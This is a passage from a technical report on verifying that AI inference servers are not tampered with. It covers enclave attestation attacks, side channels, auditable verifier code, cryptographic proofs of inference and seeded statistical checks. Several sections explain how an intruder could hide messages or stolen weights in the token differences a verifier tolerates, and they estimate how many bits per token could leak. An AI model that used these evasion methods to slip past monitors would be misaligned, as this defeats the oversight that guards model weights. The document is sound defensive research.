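Even a separate GPU may leak information if another customer uses the same server. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a program that repeatedly timed its own reads from the server's main memory. The reads slowed down when a language model on a second GPU was writing heavily to that memory. The researchers could estimate the length of the model's answer from the length of each slowdown, with a rank correlation of 0.99. If the model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, they could also tell whether it had refused a request, with up to 95.5 percent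 balanced accuracy.

The estimates succeeded from start to finish on about two thirds of fresh runs, but a common production setup with irregular traffic showed no measurable leak. The attack is not specific to enclaves, but encrypting the data would not necessarily hide its timing.

The same channel can carry deliberate messages at 20 bits a second. An intruder who got code into a verifier that is allowed to send out only verdicts could use the channel to pass a 256-bit key to a neighbouring program in about 13 seconds. Stealing 1 TB of weights this way would take more than 12,000 years. The effect almost vanished when the two programs used separate memory controllers, but the simplest protection is to let nobody else use the verifier's server.

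The table compares the attacks that can forge or help to forge an attestation.

| Attack | Access needed | What fails | Hardware | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Memory bus and operating system | Secrecy and attestation | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Out of scope; no fix |
| WireTap | Memory bus | Secrecy and attestation | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, with SGX | Out of scope; no fix |
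| Battering RAM | Memory bus | Secrecy, execution and attestation | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Out of scope; an integrity mode on newer Intel processors helps |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Secrecy, execution and attestation | AMD EPYC; demonstrated on Zen 5, with fixes for Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Firmware updates from November 2025 |
| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor | Secrecy, execution and attestation | AMD EPYC, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Firmware updates; bulletin in May 2026 |

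### Guarded rooms and registered machines

Guards, locks and cameras can keep an interposer away from the verifier, but they do not help if the machine arrives with one already installed. The Battering RAM module can sit unnoticed until someone activates it, so staff should inspect the memory modules on delivery and after every repair. Guards and repair staff could also attach an interposer, which is a reason to require two people for any work on the machine.

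Even if the verifier is guarded, an attacker can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to impersonate the verifier. As with relay attacks, the defence is for the attestation checker to accept only processors on the company's own list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, and Intel says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

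The list is useful only if nobody took a processor's key before the company registered it, so a second-hand server is a poor choice. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider may instead vouch that a processor is in one of its buildings. That protects against strangers, but the customer has to trust the provider again. A registered machine in a guarded room can still be vulnerable to Fabricked, because that attack makes the genuine machine sign the false statement.

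### Patches, revocation and short-lived keys

Only updates fix flaws like Fabricked. The checker has to require them, since an attacker who controls the host can decline to install them. AMD gives the minimum security version to require for each processor series, such as 5 for the EPYC 9005. The team should compare this minimum with the version in AMD's signed certificate, as Meta now does for WhatsApp, and raise it after each new bulletin. A machine that meets the minimum for Fabricked may still lack the later fixes for BREAKFAST.

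The updates reach customers through their server makers, which can add delay. Until the fix is available, the team can move the verifier to unaffected hardware or stop relying on its verdicts.

A manufacturer can't revoke a stolen key until someone notices the theft, and an attacker who only listens to the memory bus may leave no trace. A company that suspects one of its own machines can act faster by removing it from the list of registered processors.

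If the verifier creates and attests a new verdict-signing key every day, a stolen key is useless the next day. This does little against an attacker who has the attestation key and can attest a false signing key each day. Frequent attestation is also a weak defence against Fabricked, because the host can switch on debugging in milliseconds and could probably restore the old setting before the next check.

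Hardware from a second maker helps when a flaw affects only one design. An attacker who can forge AMD statements with Fabricked still cannot forge Intel's, so a rule that requires both would stop the attack. A second maker's hardware helps less against an attacker who can physically tamper with the machines, because TEE.fail attacked both makers' processors with the same kind of equipment. Keeping the machines in separately guarded rooms would force such an attacker to get into both.

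### When an enclave is still worth having

Current enclaves fail against a determined operator who owns the building, because the operator can attach an interposer, change the operating system and take as long as necessary. If an AI company runs the verifier in its own data centre, the verifier's attestation should not by itself convince a regulator that the company is honest. The regulator would need some control over the hardware, for instance by keeping the verifier in a third party's building or having its own staff guard the machine.

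TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM require physical access to the server, so remote intruders cannot use them. Fabricked and BREAKFAST need no physical access, which weakens the defenders' argument that enclaves still stop remote intruders. Fabricked requires altered start-up firmware, which some motherboards will not load. A cloud provider that designs its own motherboards can avoid that restriction more easily than an intruder can. BREAKFAST requires control of the hypervisor, which an intruder with full control of the host already has.

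AMD has released fixes for both, so the defenders' argument holds for an updated machine until someone finds another flaw. Between October 2025 and May 2026, AMD published three bulletins on flaws that let a host interfere with SEV-SNP's protections, and there are probably more that researchers haven't found.

An enclave inside a guarded server room is still a useful second barrier for a company that mainly fears a remote intruder stealing its model weights. An intruder with a stolen administrator password would also need an unpatched flaw to change the checking program unnoticed. An enclave helps much less if the company rents its servers and distrusts the provider, because the provider has physical access and may learn of new flaws months before the company does.

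## Writing checking code that people can audit

Attestation cannot reveal a mistake in the approved program, such as a reversed test that makes the verifier pass tampered answers. Reviewers have to find such mistakes by reading the code, so it has to be short enough to read in full.

A verifier can be much shorter than the inference server it checks, because most of an inference server's code exists to serve many customers quickly. A scheduler groups requests into batches and regroups them as answers finish. A cache keeps intermediate results so that the server doesn't repeat work for prompts with the same opening. Some servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model accepts or rejects them. Other code handles logins, billing and half-finished answers. The verifier needs none of this code, because it reads finished records and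 nobody is waiting for its output.

### What a minimal verifier contains

A minimal verifier has five parts:

1. The record parser reads the prompt, answer, seed, sampling settings and model version, and checks the record against the log's root.
2. The model's forward pass carries out the prefill re-run, which gives the token probabilities.
3. The sampler applies the seed and settings to these probabilities to pick the expected tokens.
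4. The comparison sets these tokens beside the recorded ones and scores the differences.
5. The signer puts the result into a fixed format and signs it.

The sampler is only a few lines long, but it must match the inference server's exactly. Rinberg and colleagues describe two common methods. Software from Hugging Face and Ollama uses one of them, the inverse probability transform. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.5, "large" 0.3 and "huge" 0.2, and the seed produces the random number 0.62. The sampler adds up the probabilities in order, getting 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and picks the first token whose running total exceeds 0.62, which is "large".

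The inference engine vLLM uses the Gumbel-max trick instead. For each possible token, it draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest sum. A given token is equally likely to be picked under either method, but the two methods can pick different tokens from the same seed, so a verifier that uses the wrong one would flag honest answers.

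Even a two-line sampler can contain a mistake. Rinberg and colleagues describe adding the random number to the logarithm of the probability, but their pseudocode adds it to the probability itself. Given two tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, a sampler copied from the pseudocode would pick the likelier one only about 73 percent of the time. A reviewer can spot this error by comparing the short function with the formula.

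The comparison also needs a rule for how much mismatch to tolerate, because simple code may do its arithmetic in a different order from the production engine, which adds numerical noise.

### How much code there is to read

The table compares the approximate sizes of several programs, as their developers or the press have reported them.

| Program | Purpose | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang | Production inference engine | 300,000 lines of Python |
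| Mini-SGLang | Reduced version from the same developers | 5,000 lines of Python |
| llama2.c | Andrej Karpathy's minimal program for running Llama 2 models on a CPU | 700 lines of C |
| seL4 | Small operating-system kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language |
| Linux | General-purpose operating-system kernel | 40 million lines |

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read llama2.c in half a day. SGLang would take about nine months of full-time work, and its developers would have changed much of it by then. llama2.c lacks the log checks, comparison and signature that a verifier needs. A verifier with these features and support for a current model might need a few thousand lines.

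These line counts leave out the software that SGLang and Mini-SGLang depend on. Both use PyTorch, a very large numerical library, and Nvidia's closed libraries and drivers. The GPU also has its own firmware, and the system usually runs on Linux. A fault in any of these can change a verdict, so a verifier with 3,000 lines of its own code may still have a trusted computing base of millions of lines.

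Running the model on a CPU removes the GPU's driver, firmware and libraries from the trusted computing base. llama2.c does its matrix arithmetic in plain loops that a reviewer can read. This is slow, but often fast enough for a verifier. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 140 trillion for a record of 1,000 tokens. A processor that sustained a trillion operations a second would finish in 140 seconds and could re-run 460 records in about 18 hours. Simple loops may run much slower than that, so the company might need several processors.

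### Rules for keeping it auditable

The parser handles text that an attacker wrote, so its input format should allow only one reading of each input. If a program joins two fields directly, "12" and "3" produce the same bytes as "1" and "23", and an attacker may be able to pass one record off as another. Writing each field's length before its contents prevents this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving that a provider ran the advertised model, uses such an encoding and distinguishes a missing field from an empty one. It also processes user text separately from control markers, so a user cannot create a marker by typing it.

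Storing answers in the log as four-byte token numbers can simplify the parser further, because it then has to check only the length of the record and whether each number is in the vocabulary. The verifier must also convert the numbers back to text, which needs only a lookup table, and compare the result with the text the gateway sent. Otherwise, an intruder could log the tokens the model produced but send a different answer.

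The parser should be written in a memory-safe language such as Rust. If a C program reserves 2,000 bytes for a prompt and copies in 3,000, it can overwrite whatever comes next in memory, perhaps the verdict. A Rust program would stop before writing past the end. Programmers can bypass some of Rust's checks in sections marked "unsafe", so the builder should forbid those sections, as Song does in a program for checking proofs.

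Rust does not prevent logic errors. Google wrote Rust code for a cryptographic proof about a quantum circuit, and Trail of Bits exploited both memory-safety and logic flaws in that code to forge a proof of a better circuit than Google's.

Every outside library adds code to review and another supplier to trust. A researcher at Trail of Bits tested whether 25 popular package managers, the tools that download such libraries, would detect malicious code added by a compromised server. Only two checked the integrity of every package. The verifier's builders should therefore use few libraries, keep reviewed copies of them and build the software without a network connection. The running verifier's only connections should be those that receive records and send verdicts.

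Releases should be rare, because each one needs a new review, a new reproducible build and a new approved measurement. According to a comment on MIRI's system overview, any version change in the software stack can silently stop a re-run from reproducing the original exactly. The team can avoid many releases by storing a model's dimensions and settings in a signed data file, so a new model of the same design needs no new code. Security fixes cannot wait for the next planned release, but they need the same approval as other changes.

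Two reviewers should approve every change, including changes to the build instructions and to the rule that separates "pass" from "fail". At least one reviewer should not have worked on the change. If an AI agent wrote it, both reviewers should be human.

Before each release, the team should run the verifier on records that the team has tampered with. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) tested a proof system by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and confirming that the checking program rejected every corrupted proof. A team could similarly change one token, the seed or the model version in a record and confirm that the verifier detects the change. It can also add known bad records to the live queue to expose a verifier that passes everything.

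### Formal proof and its price

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. Programmers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program should do, and then prove that the code always meets it. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example of formally verified code is seL4, a kernel that isolates programs from one another. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues gave the first proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires, which rules out errors such as writing past the end of a memory area. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

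Designing and writing the kernel took about 2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for developing tools and methods. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. If the remaining 11 person-years scaled with the amount of code, the proof for a 3,000-line verifier would take nearly four. The arithmetic in a language model could make the proof harder, because a useful specification has to define how much rounding error is acceptable.

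Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended their proof to the compiled program, so auditors no longer have to trust the compiler for the versions this later work covers. The proof still assumes correct hardware, and someone who can alter the machine's memory can violate that assumption. A proof also doesn't establish that the specification is a good one. If the specification lets the verifier ignore the last token of every answer, code that ignores it can still be proved correct.

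A team with a limited budget could write correctness proofs for only the parser, the log check, the comparison and the signer. It could then run these components in separate compartments on seL4, so that an intruder who took over the parser could not reach the signing key. A faulty GPU driver could still make the verdict wrong, because even a correct comparison would be working from the wrong probabilities.

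Researchers have also proved enclave software correct. VeriSMo, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, is a small security module that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine and manages its secrets. Its proof relies on a model of AMD's hardware, so it doesn't cover attacks such as Fabricked, which corrupts the hardware's table of memory owners. Another group presented a kernel called Atmosphere in 2025. Newer tools find much of its proof automatically, and it needs far fewer lines of proof per line of code than seL4.

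Builders can reduce the work of proving code correct by reusing proofs. *CertiFlash* (2026) presents a proof about the software that decides where a solid-state drive stores its data. The part shared across drive designs has 16,489 lines, of which only 786 describe the drive and its operations. With four designs that reuse the shared proofs, the total is 21,884 lines, which a laptop checks in 93 seconds. A company might prove the core of its verifier once and add a short proof for each new model. But *CertiFlash* proves properties of a mathematical model of the software, whereas the seL4 proof covers the C code itself.

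### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write some of these proofs, and people don't have to trust the AI because the proof assistant checks every step. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes a test in which the company Succinct used Claude and the proof assistant Lean to formalise the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review.

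People still have to check that the AI proved the right statement. In a 2026 discussion on Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean users, one participant pointed out that an AI credited with solving an open problem had only proved a trivial bound that was already known. The statement had been mislabeled as an open problem. A saboteur could deliberately cause the same kind of error by weakening a verifier's specification and supplying a valid proof that the code meets the weaker version.

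A proof about a design may also not cover the program that implements it. According to Solberg, Anthropic used Lean to prove the protocol of FlashProve, its system for proving inference, but only tested the C++ and GPU code. These examples suggest that AI makes it easier to prove mathematical claims. They don't show how much of seL4's 20 person-years AI would save, because most of that work concerned the behaviour of real C code.

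### A warhead inspector with a 1970s processor

Arms control offers an example of two parties auditing the same machine, including its hardware. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but the country that owns it will not reveal the design. A device can measure the object's radiation and show only whether it matches a reference. The inspector may suspect that the device always shows a match, while the owner may suspect that it secretly stores the measurements.

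Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype of such a device, described in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). It uses the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, with features large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Its designers could not have foreseen this use, so they are unlikely to have hidden a back door for it.

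The same approach cannot work for a whole verifier. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many to inspect this way. The 6502 would be too slow. It has no instruction for multiplication, and even if it managed 10,000 multiplications a second, it would take more than 200 years to re-run a single 1,000-token record on a 70-billion-parameter model.

An old processor such as the 6502 could still do the final comparison, because two lists of 500 token numbers take up 4 kilobytes and it can address 64 kilobytes of memory. Both sides could inspect the processor and its short program, then watch a lamp for the result. But the expected tokens would come from a modern processor, which could supply a false list that matches the record.

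### Checking a proof instead of re-running the model

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a small trusted program check a large computation done on untrusted hardware. The machine that runs the model also produces the proof, and the verifier runs only a proof checker, which needs neither a GPU nor the weights. An intruder who controls the proving machine, its drivers and its libraries can refuse to produce a proof, but has only a negligible chance of getting a proof of a false result accepted.

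The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. The proving machine then runs the model and commits to the intermediate results. The checker requests random combinations of these results, which it can test without repeating the whole computation.

Many systems use a method called sumcheck. Suppose the proving machine reports that four products in a calculation are 0, 2, 3 and 6, and that they add up to 11. The formula g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy gives these four values when x and y are each 0 or 1.

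1. The proving machine adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, 5x + 3.
2. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11. It then picks a random number for x, say 4, which gives 23.
3. The proving machine sends the formula with x = 4, which is 7y + 8.
4. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 8 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 23. It picks a random y, say 5, which gives 43.
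5. The checker uses the commitments to confirm that g(4, 5) is 43.

If the machine had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false expression in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false expression agrees with the true one for at most one value of x. The machine would almost certainly have to send another false expression in step 3, and step 5 would expose it. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders. Solberg's system, Sable, draws its random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities. The method saves work because a sum of a billion products needs only about 30 rounds.

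Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models like Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical overhead of 1,000 times or more. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

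Newer systems are much faster. Sable proves a pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because the GPU is faster. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Lagrange Labs, which builds the system, generate proofs for whole answers from two smaller models. According to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is technically tractable with current methods.

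The table gives the developers' own figures, which for FlashProve come from Solberg's comparison.

| System | Source | Model | Proving time | Proof size or checking time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB; 19 seconds on one CPU core | Proofs gradually reveal the weights |
| FlashProve | Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16 billion active per token | 223 seconds for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | By default, each proof checks one token |
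| DeepProve | Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds | Small models |
| FlashProve-Next | Song | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MiB; about 10 milliseconds | Tolerates substantial tampering at its default setting |

### What a proof checker still has to trust

The checker needs the right commitment to the weights, and Solberg warns that it must never come from the server under test. The same applies to the model's other constants. As with a re-run, the checker also needs a true log record and a random seed that the server could not choose.

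The proof checker's code has to be correct, and errors in its mathematics can be hard to spot. Sable calculates with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2 billion, as a 12-hour clock shows 15:00 as 3. If a sum could exceed that prime, an attacker might substitute a different sum with the same remainder. Solberg therefore proves a limit for every intermediate result. A reviewer who understood the code but not these limits could miss a serious flaw.

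Exact proofs also require changes to the inference server. Sable replaces the model's usual rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the company has to serve this version of the model to its customers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 percent of positions, and it scored 81.8 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 83.2 percent for the ordinary model. But an honest server always reproduces the same tokens, so the verifier no longer has to allow for numerical noise.

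The proofs can leak the weights. Each Sable proof reveals a few random pieces of encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct the whole model. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. A company with a secret model would have to keep the proofs inside its protected area and let out only the verdicts. Even a proof that hides the weights could carry stolen data if an intruder controlled some of its bits. A Sable proof is 135 MiB, about 70,000 times as large as a typical 2-kilobyte answer.

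FlashProve hides the weights, but it is less suited to finding hidden messages. It does not check how the server sampled its tokens, and by default it checks only the most likely token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard. Sable checks every token, including the random choice used to pick it, so an intruder cannot hide a message by swapping "big" for "large".

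Song keeps the server's ordinary arithmetic and proves only random samples of the computation and the generated tokens. At the default setting, a server could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. That is acceptable for Song's purpose of catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it would let a thief hide a great deal of data.

The number of samples comes from the same formula as for random checks of the log. If half the tokens are bad, the probability that 105 samples miss all of them is 1 in 2^105. Song needs a probability this small because a dishonest server could try up to 2^64 times in private and publish only a proof that passes. The system draws three separate sets, or 315 samples. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent of tokens requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song does not guarantee detection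 of tampering below the chosen tolerance.

Anchuri and colleagues give up more certainty for speed. Their proving machine commits to the output of every artificial neuron. The checker picks a random neuron in the last layer, recomputes its value from its inputs, then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt. Producing a proof takes milliseconds. In their experiments, the method detected models that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. However, they only conjecture that forgery is hard in general. Changing a few words in an answer is also a much smaller deviation than changing the model.

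A company that wants exact proofs can apply them to a random sample of answers. At Sable's speed, generating 460 proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model would take one GPU about 12 hours if each record had 4,096 tokens. Checking them would take about two and a half hours on one CPU core.

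## Telling tampering from numerical noise

Exact proofs avoid rounding differences by changing the model's arithmetic, but a verifier that re-runs ordinary inference has to tolerate them. If it uses different hardware or simpler code, it rounds numbers differently from the inference server, and this occasionally changes which token scores highest. An attacker can hide data in the differences that the verifier tolerates.

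### Why honest runs differ

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models often use a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and they need billions of additions for each token.

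A GPU program, or kernel, splits a long sum among many small processors, and the fastest split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling at once. Rinberg and colleagues call this dependence the most common source of numerical noise. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's answers significantly, because a small early difference can lead to a different text. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

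Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of their sub-networks, called experts. A small rounding difference can change which experts process a token. Other requests in the batch can also change this if experts have limited capacity. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that 1.65 and 1.75 percent of honest tokens from two such models did not match the re-run, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 percent for two ordinary (dense) models. They caution that four models are too few to conclude that expert selection causes the difference. They also ran one request at a time, so a busy production server may be noisier.

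### Scoring a token against the seed

A mismatch between two nearly tied tokens is ordinary, but a mismatch between a clear favourite and an unlikely token is not. Rinberg and colleagues therefore give each token a fixed-seed sampling likelihood (FSSL). This is the probability that an honest server would pick the token *t*, given the recorded seed *σ* and normal numerical noise:

FSSL(*t* | *σ*) = Pr[Sample(*p*, *σ*) = *t*]

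Here *p* is the list of token probabilities, which varies slightly between honest runs, and Sample is the sampling step. The verifier flags a token if its likelihood falls below a threshold, which the team sets using honest traffic. Measuring the likelihood directly would take many re-runs of every answer, so the verifier does one prefill re-run instead, and the team assumes the noise around the result follows a bell curve.

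The table shows one position in an answer. The sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick, so the token with the highest total wins.

| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total | Gap to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| large | 4.90 | 0.38 | 5.28 | 0.02 |
| huge | 4.50 | −0.20 | 4.30 | 1.00 |

The re-run picks "big", but a rounding error of 0.03 in either of the top two scores could make "large" win. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give a formula for the logarithm of the likelihood that needs only the gap, Δ, and the assumed size of the noise, *s*:

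score = ln Φ(−Δ / (*s*√2))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With *s* = 0.1, "big" scores −0.69, "large" −0.81 and "huge" about −28. With a threshold of −5, the verifier accepts "big" and "large" and flags "huge". An attacker who knows the seed can then send one bit at this position by choosing between the two accepted tokens. With *s* = 1, "huge" scores −1.4 and passes too, which gives the attacker three choices, or about 1.6 bits. When the winning token leads by a wide margin, only one token passes, so the attacker can't send any information.

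A check that ignores the seed can measure only how likely the tokens were overall, so it is easier to evade. Karvonen and colleagues altered a model and then adjusted its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the average likelihood of its tokens looked normal. The check without the seed did little better than chance, but the check that used the seed still detected the change.

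### How much data can still leak

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations, generating up to 500 tokens for each prompt. They counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position and assumed that an attacker could use any of them, rather than simulating a particular attacker. If the verifier accepts *n* tokens, the position can carry at most log₂ *n* bits.

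The likelihood estimate gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the worst possible score on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model. The researchers therefore added a second test, which looks at the token's rank in the model's list before the sampler adds randomness. In their main results, a token with a low likelihood counts as "suspicious" if it ranks in the top 8 and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. A suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, compared with about 16 for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

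With both tests, the leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below 0.5 percent of the 16 bits per token that an unchecked server could send, or 0.08 bits per token. The slowdown in the running example, from about a day to more than 200 days, is based on this figure. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the protection only slightly.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. The text of the results section does not resolve the discrepancy, but the plots measure the rate in percent, which favours 0.01 percent. Tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also support the lower rate. They applied the rule to 250 honest responses from Llama-3.2-3B, and their alarm rates imply that only about four contained a dangerous token. If each of those contained one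 such token, the rate is just under 0.01 percent of some 52,000 tokens. A rate of 1 percent would have produced more than 500 such tokens.

Even the lower rate causes a lot of work, because a verifier that checks 12,460 answers of 500 tokens a day would flag about 620 honest tokens. The rate also leaves out suspicious tokens, and a team that ignores those gives the attacker more room than the 0.5 percent figure suggests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated an attacker who did not know the seed and chose among the model's likeliest tokens. This attack carried an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token without producing a dangerous token. The simulation's settings may differ from those behind the 0.5 percent result, but the team still has to limit the number of suspicious tokens as well.

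### Detecting a changed model

Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of seeded score to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The researchers then introduced faults and measured how many tokens they needed to tell faulty batches from honest ones.

With the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced to 4 bits, a faulty batch of 300 tokens scored worse than an honest one in more than 99.9 percent of comparisons. Detecting nearly every faulty batch while limiting false alarms to 1 percent took about 1,000 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect on two smaller models. Evidence of these faults adds up quickly because they affect every answer, whereas a thief can choose to alter only a few tokens.

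In one simulated fault, which is closer to what a thief might do, the server ignored the model's probabilities at 1 percent of positions and picked one of the top two tokens at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal this fault when the honest comparison data came from several types of server. When the researchers counted only the most extreme 0.01 percent of scores, they could detect it reliably with 10,000 tokens. They recommend watching several such statistics at once.

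They also tested a more sensitive method, in which the server sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values with its answer. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated the text. An attacker could write a message, run it through the real model and send a matching fingerprint, so this method cannot replace the seeded check.

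### When the verifier's hardware or software differs

The table uses data from Karvonen and colleagues, who ran the verifier on an Nvidia H200 GPU with vLLM. In each row, only one token in 1,000 had a larger gap to the winning token than the value shown. The last two rows show deliberate faults.

| Inference server | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 with vLLM, like the verifier | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
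| Four H200s with vLLM | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| One A100, an older GPU, with vLLM | 0.12 | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Four A100s with vLLM | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| One H200 with Hugging Face software | 0.12 | 0.21 | 5.24 |
| Fault: 8-bit intermediate results | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| Fault: 4-bit weights | 2.69 | 3.11 | 3.07 |

For the two dense models, changing the GPU or the software made almost no difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which routes tokens to experts, an honest server with a single A100 or with Hugging Face software produced larger gaps than the 4-bit fault did. A threshold loose enough to accept those servers would let a thief tamper a great deal without being detected. When the researchers matched the verifier's hardware and software to the server's, they could detect even the smallest faults on this model with a few thousand tokens.

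All of these machines used GPUs. No known published measurements show how far a CPU verifier's results differ from a GPU server's, although verifiers that use CPU enclaves or simple programs such as llama2.c would need them. More precise arithmetic on the CPU would not solve the problem, because the server's own rounding errors would remain. A builder has to measure the difference on the actual model before choosing a CPU, and take particular care if the model is expert-routed.

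Ordinary settings can also look like tampering. Karvonen and colleagues compared their own copy of Llama 3.1 8B with five public services that offer the model. Two of the services that differed most used an older version of the template that wraps each prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Differences in how software draws random numbers can have the same effect. Rinberg and colleagues point out that some software, such as Ollama, skips the random draw when only one token is left to choose from. If the verifier makes that draw anyway, it uses the wrong random numbers from then on.

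Neither group tested speculative decoding, which many production servers use. Both propose versions of the check for it, and the version in *DiFR* requires the server to record how it chose each token. A compromised server could falsify that record, so the builder would have to work out how much data the false entries could carry.

### Watching for months without false alarms

A verifier that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token will eventually flag honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that this happened within 250 honest responses in nearly every simulated stream. Rinberg and colleagues did not propose this rule. The newer method lets the team check the evidence after every response and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, however long the verifier runs.

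The method works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars. The verifier keeps a similar running total:

1. The team collects responses while it trusts the server. It uses them to set seven thresholds for the margin, which is the winning token's lead over the runner-up in the re-run.
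2. On a fresh set of honest responses, the team measures how often a response contains a mismatch at or above each margin. It takes a cautious upper limit, *q*, for each rate.
3. The verifier starts a total of 1 for each threshold. After every response, it multiplies the total by 1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*), where *A* is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 if it did not. The size of the bet, *λ*, depends only on earlier responses.
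4. The verifier averages the seven totals and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200.

Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5. A response with a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If 10 percent of honest responses contain a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If tampering raises the rate to 40 percent, the average factor is 2.5 and the total soon grows. The 1 percent limit on false alarms is made up of 0.5 percent for an unlucky run of bets and 0.5 percent for the chance that the team set *q* too low.

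The method has difficulty catching attackers who know the seed and change a token only where the top two candidates are nearly tied. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated streams that the method caught within 250 responses, for three speeds of this attack on each model.

| Model | Slowest attack | Middle | Fastest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (dense) | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
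| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
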